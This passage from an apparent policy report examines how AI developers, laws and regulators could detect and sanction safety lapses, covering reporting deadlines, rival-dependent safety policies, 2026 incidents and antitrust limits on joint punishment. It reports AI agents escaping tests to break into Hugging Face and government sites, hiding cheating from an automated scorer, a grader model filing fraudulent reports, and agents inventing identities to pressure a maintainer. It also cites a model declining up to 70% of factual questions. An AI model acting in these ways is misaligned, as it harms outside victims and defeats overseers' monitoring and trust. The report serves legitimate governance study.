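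Two other promises could help competitors watch one another. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their safety tests in standard formats and collect them in one public database. If they do, anyone could notice that B's newest model was missing or that B had left out a test A and C had run. Governments also plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. An employee of B who knew about the escape might then be able to report it, though to a government rather than to A.

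### Incident duties in law

A state or the European Union can order a developer to report and punish it for refusing. METR summarised the main laws in July 2026. They differ most in their deadlines and penalties:

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
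| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in New York | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay", and 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

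The three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed set fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and brought the rest of the law closer to California's.

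New York's fines are a simple form of graduated sanction, because a repeat offender can pay three times as much. In California the fine depends on how serious the violation is. Both states' maximum fines are small compared with what a frontier developer might gain from a violation. In the earlier example, B stood to gain $10 million by hiding an escape. A single $1 million fine wouldn't deter B even if the state were certain to find out. But the state could count several violations, and the publicity might cost B more than the fine.

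European fines are much larger than California's. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover, a 3% fine is $600 million. If the authorities had an even chance of catching a breach and never fined an innocent firm, that fine would deter breaches worth up to $300 million to the developer. Under the same assumptions, a single fine in California would deter only those worth up to $500,000.

Europe also has more enforcement steps. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can open a structured dialogue with a developer before it demands documents or changes. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. It can also test the model, order the developer to reduce the risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. The developer can challenge a fine before the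 EU's Court of Justice. This comes close to the pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, with persuasion at the base and loss of the market at the top.

The AI Act states the duty to report serious incidents only briefly, so the EU's code of practice fills in the details. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of the resolution. The code separates early notice from later explanation, which addresses the Forum's complaint about deadlines set as if the company already knew what went wrong.

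OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules. Meta refused to sign, so it must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act. Meta must still report serious incidents without "undue delay", but the Commission would have to argue about what that phrase means, whereas it could hold OpenAI to the number of days set in the code.

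None of these laws requires a developer to warn its competitors. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the yearly summary that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from 2027 will combine and anonymise them. If B reported its agents' escape on time, A, C and D might learn a year later only that some developer had had an incident. If they needed to know within the week how the agents got out, they would have to hear it from B. Delayed, anonymised summaries fit the aim of California's law, which the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote describes as producing evidence for future policy.

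Illinois law will give competitors slightly more information about large developers. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has a safety framework, follows it and publishes the required reports. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the findings. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and an edited copy of the audit report.

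According to METR, the audit covers only procedure. An auditor could confirm that B carried out every test in its framework without asking whether the tests were good. B would also choose the auditor, so part of the problem that distorted audits in Gujarat would remain. But the developer must hand over whatever the audit reasonably requires, and it can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read the documents on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement. Developers could use the same arrangement when an expert inspects an escape.

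Illinois also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the penalty for operating without a statement is only $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million yearly revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

### Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

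The frameworks that developers published after Seoul are now partly enforceable. California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and New York and Illinois will be able to do the same. However, three leading developers have policies that tie their safeguards to their competitors' conduct.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

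The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. The company's own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to keep to any minimum if they don't.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a clause like OpenAI's in a footnote. Version 3, of February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. It explains that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it considers the risk of catastrophe significant and believes it is ahead of its competitors.

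In a repeated game, reciprocity means complying while others comply and withdrawing cooperation from those who cheat. OpenAI's clause does this to a small extent. Suppose its framework requires safeguards of level 10 on some scale, and a rival gains six months by releasing an equally dangerous model with safeguards of level 4. OpenAI could then drop to level 5 and recover most of the lost time. If the rival expects this, it has less to gain from weakening its safeguards.

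But another developer with the same clause could also go down to level 5, and the public would then face three weakly protected models instead of one. The careless rival loses only its head start, and it gets no hearing, although OpenAI might have misjudged the rival's safeguards. As a sanction, the clause has the same fault as the trigger strategy in the theory, which punishes a breach by repeating it. In practice, the clause mostly lets OpenAI out of its own commitment, within limits, since OpenAI can't go below the weakest developer and must say publicly what it is doing.

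Google DeepMind's clause allows exit on broader grounds. More generously, it could reflect the attitude of Ostrom's irrigators, who kept the rules as long as most of their neighbours did. Those farmers could tell whether their neighbours were complying because guards fined offenders almost every day. If each AI developer waits for proof that the others have adopted similar measures, and none can check, all of them may delay adopting their own.

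Anthropic's promise to match its competitors helps raise safety standards, because when one company improves, Anthropic must improve too. Its promise to delay applies only while it leads, so a developer in second place could continue at full speed without breaking a similar policy. In a close race, each company may sincerely believe that it is second.

State law doesn't remove these exits. If a framework lets a developer lower its safeguards in response to a rival's actions, one that does so has probably complied with the framework. California also lets a developer rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

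### Who could act against developer B

| Text | Duty | Who checks | Who decides a dispute | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Use shared information only for safety; any duty to share is unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework, and stop if risk is intolerable | The company | The company | Criticism |
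| White House accord, 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | The company's own team, auditor and board committee | Nobody | No set penalty; possibly a consumer-protection case |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Warn of serious incidents, allow outside tests, publish risks | Independent experts for models, nobody named for warnings | Nobody | No set penalty |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Report critical incidents and follow a published framework | State agencies, plus an auditor in Illinois | The courts, if the state sues | Fines |
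| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents and reduce systemic risk | The AI Office | The Commission, then the EU's court | Binding orders, fines, removal from the market |
| Companies' own policies | Keep safeguards, with exceptions when rivals don't | The company, and state agencies where the law applies | The company, then the courts | Fines if the company broke the policy as written |

If B had accepted every text in the table, A's best argument would rest on the Paris Call, since agents that leave a test environment without permission are at least a partial loss of control. B could reply that the incident wasn't serious, and the Paris Call doesn't appoint anyone to decide whether it was. A would have to persuade the European AI Office or an American state to take up the case to get access to B's logs. A might also withhold its own warnings until B explained itself, if the Forum's unpublished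 terms allow it.

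## What AI developers have done so far when one of them fell short

In July 2026 OpenAI was in much the same position as developer B, except that its agents had broken into another company and the victim had already told the public. More incidents at OpenAI and its rivals came to light over the following months.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face found the intruders itself and disclosed the attack on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that a system of AI agents had reached some of its internal data and credentials. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was behind it, and neither did OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

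On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own network, and a day later they linked it to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. If the hypothetical agreement's 72-hour deadline ran from when a company's security team understood what had happened, OpenAI would have met it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security problem on July 5 didn't realise how significant this was. Their teams made repairs, the tests resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident therefore depends heavily on whose awareness counts.

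In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. In a fuller account in August, it said the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Both can be true, since the alert concerned OpenAI's own network, but readers of the first statement might have thought OpenAI had caught its agents without help.

The best-documented response from a rival was Anthropic's audit of its own test runs. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of them for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that within a day, the company found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the first in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27, though it could at first reach only two, neither of which had noticed anything.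 It disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30. Anthropic later identified a fourth incident and says a wider scan found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report and encouraged other labs to search their own records. It also explained how its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. For example, Claude had got online through a connection that someone left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw. The comparison may be fair, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. In July it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, but by August 31 it blamed both.

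Hugging Face investigated the attack together with OpenAI rather than starting a public quarrel, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for the collaboration. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams access to its models. Macaulay found that companies in Wisconsin also tended to work through problems together rather than quarrel.

Public officials pressed OpenAI harder. By July 23, members of Congress had proposed a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating well before the state sued in November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises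 a disclosure framework within weeks*.

Security researchers and executives wanted more details about the hack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the 23-page report from Hugging Face, the victim, with OpenAI's short update. On August 26, OpenAI published 37 pages, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages.

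OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Contrary to a common belief about the attack, the two organisations found that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to hide their cheating from an automated scorer. But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13, which left out the warning in May and the decisions of July 5.

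### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work for two weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI didn't answer when Reuters asked when the two weeks had begun.

OpenAI again paused training of its latest models on September 25, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the agencies involved. The incidents didn't appear to have exposed any non-public information. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said separately that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department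 website. OpenAI did not confirm this.

Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

These pauses slowed the companies down, as a sanction would, but each company chose what to stop and when to restart. Rivals couldn't check whether OpenAI had paused for the full two weeks, so they had little reason to slow down in return. In September Altman criticised companies for saying "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible", according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. But OpenAI's own framework has an exception that depends on what rivals do.

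Under one of OpenAI's new internal rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would suit an agreement that treats stopping a danger as a separate step from punishing the firm.

### Incidents that took longer to come out

OpenAI has already made B's argument that an incident wasn't serious enough to report. In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The Next Web observed that the episode doesn't fit neatly into any of the European code of practice's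 categories, so the code wouldn't clearly have settled whether OpenAI had to report it.

OpenAI then wrote a framework for disclosing such cases. Employees can flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. OpenAI hopes this will lead to common standards for the industry, but for now the company that had the incident decides whether outsiders hear about it. OpenAI's first batch of disclosures under the framework contained six cases, at least three of which it had discovered on May 25, nearly four months earlier.

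By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet.

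In the most recent of the 19 cases, from October 6, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. This case is relevant to developers that hope to use AI to monitor other AI.

The slowest disclosures caused trouble with governments even when the damage was small. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

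In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could heavily penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply.

An evaluator can also cause an incident. In late July, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that agents tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities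 to pressure its maintainer.

The institute disclosed the incident about a week after the test and knew of no real-world harm. It had deliberately given the models internet access, so its report covered its own precautions as well as the companies' models. Since both companies' models had misbehaved, neither company was well placed to use the incident against the other. In October Anthropic published an assessment that called Claude's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

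The table compares how the main incidents of 2026 became known:

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it known | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 9–13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | July 16 and July 21 |
| Claude's first three known break-ins | From April | Anthropic | July 30 |
| UK institute's test | Late July | The institute | August 4 |
| Takeover of a German wiki | Spring | Reuters | Early September |
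| Medicare portal breach | June | OpenAI told the government | September |
| Agents on US federal websites | Summer | OpenAI and Transluce | Late September |

No rival developer exposed any of these incidents. Most took place in private tests that competitors couldn't see, and sometimes even the company responsible didn't know about them. OpenAI accounts for most of the cases, but that doesn't prove it is the most careless developer, because it published many of them itself, some only after outsiders had reported them. A company that searched less thoroughly or kept quiet would look safer.

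Governments may act where rival developers haven't. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, Euronews reported in October. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the companies may be able to contest the Commission's power to investigate.

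### Testing a rival's models and checking its claims

OpenAI and Anthropic have published results from inspecting each other's models once, in August 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some safeguards to make this possible.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. In a test of factual accuracy, OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

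Competitors can evidently publish unflattering results about each other without a public quarrel, at least when both have agreed to the tests. But the exchange covered only released models, so it couldn't have revealed escapes like those of 2026.

METR has seen more of Anthropic's internal data than a competitor could expect to see. On November 5, 2026, it published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

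Readers couldn't easily judge who was right, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up. This is a sensible reason to keep it from OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why a regulator or a second evaluator shouldn't read it in confidence.

The disagreement mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if Anthropic observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On November 10, Anthropic said in a filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

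METR's criticism may have influenced Anthropic's decision five days later, but the timing doesn't prove it. Anthropic had another reason to be careful about what it said, because it was about to sell shares to the public and American law punishes companies that mislead investors.

An evaluator that disagrees with a company can publish its opinion, if its contract allows, and tell readers how much the company removed. It can also refuse to work with the company again, but then it loses access. It can't rewrite the company's risk report or release the evidence. Its contract could let it take the dispute to the company's board, as INPO did at Peach Bottom.

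### Sanctions over copying and competition

Anthropic has publicly penalised OpenAI, but not over safety. On August 1, 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product.

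OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard industry practice and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for safety evaluations and performance comparisons. The sanction therefore removed a commercial benefit but was meant to leave safety testing intact, which is a good model for any penalty between developers. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said the cut-off was unrelated to the two companies' exchange of safety tests.

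Competition may have influenced Anthropic as much as the breach did. Two months earlier, it had sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

AI developers have also acted together against outsiders. On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. The copying works by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. This can save much of the cost of developing a capable model, and the resulting products are often free or cheaper than the originals.

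The three companies planned to use the Frontier Model Forum, which they already used for safety warnings, to detect these attempts and report them publicly. This time the suspected wrongdoers were companies outside the Forum, so each firm could help the others without accusing a fellow member. All three would also gain if the copying stopped.

### Whether property explains the difference

A cynical reading of these cases is that developers readily enforce rules when somebody threatens their property but seldom when only safety is at stake. Anthropic cut off OpenAI over coding tools but commended it for disclosing an attack on another company. Neither company's published account of the summer mentions a penalty from a competitor.

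But in 2025 OpenAI was Anthropic's customer, so Anthropic had a contract and could switch off the service. It had no comparable control over OpenAI's testing in 2026. Where Anthropic does have such control, it has used it for safety. After the summer's incidents, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to safety practices such as isolating the test from the internet by default, monitoring it as it runs and stopping it if the model goes beyond its instructions.

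Hugging Face's conduct also doesn't fit the cynical reading well. OpenAI's agents had violated its property, and it reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, but it later thanked OpenAI publicly. Hugging Face competes less directly with OpenAI than Anthropic does, so rivalry may explain more than property does.

Legal risk may also hold developers back. A company can usually end a customer's access on its own if its contract allows, but several developers that jointly punished OpenAI might face a competition lawsuit. According to FDD's brief, competition law has made AI companies cautious even about the plan to share information about copying, because the shared material could include user data or information that affects prices.

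Developers may also have put pressure on OpenAI in private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* explains that the Forum's members exchange information confidentially. A complaint to OpenAI's safety team might also never become public.

Anthropic had another reason for restraint. Within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, it knew that its own models had broken into real companies, so harsh criticism of OpenAI would soon have looked hypocritical. Meta, which disclosed a breakout of its own, was in a similar position. A developer with a clean record could have complained more freely, but only after searching its own tests as thoroughly as Anthropic did.

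There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart. A better test would be a case in which a developer broke a written safety promise that its rivals had a contractual right to enforce. If the rivals still did nothing, lack of power would no longer be a good explanation.

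## What competition and contract law allow competitors to impose on each other

Even if contracts allowed AI developers to punish one another, doing so jointly could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

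Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", or in themselves, including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output. A plaintiff who proves such an agreement doesn't have to show that it harmed competition, and the defendants can't justify it by its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". They ask how much power the firms have over the market, how the agreement affects competition, and whether something less restrictive would have brought the same benefits. Holland & Knight, a law firm, considers the choice between the two tests decisive for any agreement to slow AI development.

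Anyone injured by an illegal agreement can recover three times their loss plus legal costs, and the Department of Justice can prosecute price fixing and similar conduct as a crime. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, so Anthropic took little risk under Section 1 when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025. The risk would have been much greater if Anthropic and Google had agreed to cut off OpenAI.

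### Four rulings on private punishment

In the 1930s, American makers of expensive dresses complained that rivals copied their designs and sold the copies cheaply. Neither patent nor copyright law prevented this. The 176 manufacturers in the Fashion Originators' Guild agreed not to supply shops that sold copies, and about 12,000 retailers promised to cooperate, many of them under pressure. The guild sent inspectors into shops, audited its members' books and heavily fined members that supplied a blacklisted shop. It also ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy.

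In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order to end the guild's scheme. It called the guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and courts, and held that the boycott would have been illegal even if state law had banned the copying. Monitors, judges and appeals help private enforcement work, but having them didn't make the guild's boycott lawful.

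In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect the direct telephone lines over which Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, did business with them. It refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that such a collective refusal to deal would ordinarily be illegal per se. The exchange's duty under federal securities law to police its members might have justified the order, but only if the exchange had given Silver notice, reasons and a chance to answer.

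Safety was the main defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and make bridges and buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

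Courts can still take safety into account indirectly. For example, a common testing standard may help customers compare AI models, and a court can count that as a benefit to competition. But a court that follows the engineers' case won't weigh a loss of competition against the lives an agreement might save.

The most lenient of the four rulings is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices but lost its share of the profits. The Supreme Court held that such an expulsion isn't illegal per se unless the group has market power or controls something firms need to compete. The lack of a hearing didn't make the expulsion illegal either, because the cooperative, unlike the stock exchange, wasn't relying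 on another federal law to excuse its conduct.

### What developers A, C and D could do to developer B

These rulings suggest that whether a sanction is legal depends largely on the duty it enforces. A fine for hiding a model's escape enforces a promise to share warnings, which leaves every developer free to compete. But if developers agreed to limit how quickly they train models, they would be limiting output, and a court that struck down that limit would also strike down any fine for breaking it.

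| Step against B | Risk under Section 1 | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A privately asks B for an explanation | Very low, since A acts alone | A doesn't ask B to change its prices or release dates |
| A, C and D jointly report B to a regulator | Very low, since the law protects petitions to government | The report is sincere and accurate |
| The group publishes a finding that B broke its promise | Low to moderate | A neutral expert writes it, and customers stay free to buy from B |
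| The group fines B | Moderate | B accepted the fine in advance, and it enforces only a disclosure duty |
| The group stops sending B its warnings | Moderate | B can still compete without them |
| The group expels B | Moderate to high | B gets a hearing, and membership isn't essential for doing business |
| Cloud companies jointly refuse to sell B computing power | Very high | Each company decides alone |

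Even a private complaint can lead to a secret deal to restrict competition, for example if B offered to postpone its next model and A agreed to drop the matter in return. C and D would also still know nothing about the escape.

Publication is safer if it informs customers without binding them. The American Petroleum Institute took a long time to approve a new type of rod for oil pumps, and the manufacturer sued. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled for the institute because oil companies were still free to buy the rod without that approval.

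The American Society of Mechanical Engineers lost a similar dispute because a company had used its name against a rival. An executive of the company, which made safety devices for boilers, sat on one of the society's committees and helped draft a question about the rival's device. The committee's chairman answered in a letter implying that the device was unsafe, and the company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable. A body that publishes findings about B should therefore give the staff of A, C and D no part in preparing them. It should also get its facts right, since B could sue for defamation over a false accusation.

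The more suspension or expulsion threatens B, the greater the legal risk. If B can compete well without the group's warnings, suspending it is probably lawful but won't worry it much. If insurers, government buyers or cloud companies come to require membership, expulsion would be a serious threat, but a court would be more likely to condemn it under the *Northwest* test. The joint refusal to sell computing power would hurt B the most and carries the greatest legal risk. In the Entrust case, the browser makers Google and Mozilla avoided this problem by deciding separately from the same public evidence.

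Antitrust law doesn't always require a hearing before expulsion, but other law may. California courts have required private associations to treat people fairly when membership is practically necessary for their work. Under a California statute for nonprofit mutual benefit corporations, a common legal form for trade associations, an expulsion or suspension is considered fair if the member gets 15 days' notice with reasons and a chance to be heard at least five days before the decision takes effect.

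Fifteen days is too long to leave a dangerous test running, which is another reason to keep the duty to pause separate from any punishment. A court would probably accept a short pause ordered by a neutral expert for one faulty test more readily than a general power to stop a rival's training. A hearing before expulsion is worthwhile even where the law does not require one, because the record would help A, C and D prove that they expelled B for safety reasons.

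### Joint research and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects some cooperation between competitors. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss instead of three times that amount.

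Developers that jointly studied how to contain agents could use this protection. It wouldn't cover a promise to slow down their separate research, because the statute excludes most restrictions on what participants do outside the joint project. It also excludes exchanging information about costs, prices or marketing unless the project reasonably requires it.

A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to organisations that develop voluntary standards. The organisation must be open, balance the interests involved, work by consensus, and provide due process and an appeal. The amendment covers writing a standard and checking whether products meet it, but it protects only the organisation itself. Companies that take part can still face triple damages, so A, C and D would gain little from it if they used a standards body to drive B out of the market.

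### European competition law

The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Companies can defend such an agreement if it brings efficiencies, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and any prohibited terms are void, so one developer couldn't collect a fine from another under them.

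The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are fairly favourable to standards. An agreement on a standard normally raises no problem if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and the standard is available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An agreement that penalises B for non-compliance doesn't meet the condition that compliance be voluntary. It isn't automatically illegal, but the four companies would have to examine its effects and perhaps defend it under the treaty's exception. The guidelines are much stricter about companies that use a standard to keep competitors out, for example by pressing others not to sell products that don't comply.

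The Court of Justice raised a similar concern about sanctions in its 2023 judgment on the International Skating Union. The union, which organised its own competitions, threatened skaters with bans, at one time for life, for entering competitions it hadn't authorised. The court upheld the Commission's finding that this restricted competition by object. The union had no transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria to limit its power to authorise events and punish skaters. Developers that judged a rival by an undefined term such as "serious" would be open to the same criticism.

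The European Commission has also punished rivals for holding back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers could argue in their defence that a slowdown would aim to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreement was bad for the environment. But the Commission treated the limits on technical development as a cartel even though the carmakers hadn't fixed any prices.

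### When an agreed fine is a penalty

If competition law permits a fine, A still has to collect it. American and English courts won't enforce a contract term that exists to punish. In the United States, companies may agree in advance what one will owe the other for a breach, but the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss would be to prove. California is somewhat more lenient with commercial contracts and requires the objecting company to prove that the sum was unreasonable when the parties signed.

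This conflicts with the economics of deterrence. In the earlier example, B would gain $10 million by hiding an escape. If the others catch half of such breaches and never punish an innocent firm, the fine must be at least $20 million to deter B. But A, C and D might each lose about $2 million from having to search their systems later and in a hurry. B could then argue that the $14 million above their combined loss of $6 million is a punishment.

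English law might allow more of it. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court decided that a sum is a penalty if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In one of the cases before it, a driver had to pay £85 for overstaying in a free car park. He had caused the operator no loss, but the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing spaces for other people. Developers have at least as strong an interest in prompt warnings, although a judge might still ask why the sum had to be $20 million.

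Graduated sanctions suit these rules well because English judges have long been suspicious of a single sum payable for both trivial and serious breaches. A sum of $250,000 for each day a notice is late, up to a limit, is easier to defend because the danger to the other developers grows as they wait.

The four firms could also use other kinds of payment:

- B pays for an expert's investigation if it misses a deadline. The bill is a real cost of the breach, so a court is unlikely to call it a penalty.
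- Each member leaves a deposit with a neutral party. The member may still challenge an excessive forfeiture, but the others don't have to chase it for the money.
- Each member pays a yearly fee of, say, $10 million and gets $8 million back if an inspector confirms that it complied. This resembles a reward for compliance, although an American court might look past the label.

High fees could shut out smaller developers, which would bring back the antitrust problem, so the fee should depend on a member's size. If the money were paid to a research charity, A, C and D would not profit from accusing B, but it would be harder for them to describe the fee as compensation for their own losses. An arbitrator could avoid part of this problem by ordering B to hand over the missing notice, which the others need more than the money.

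### The lawsuit over slowing down

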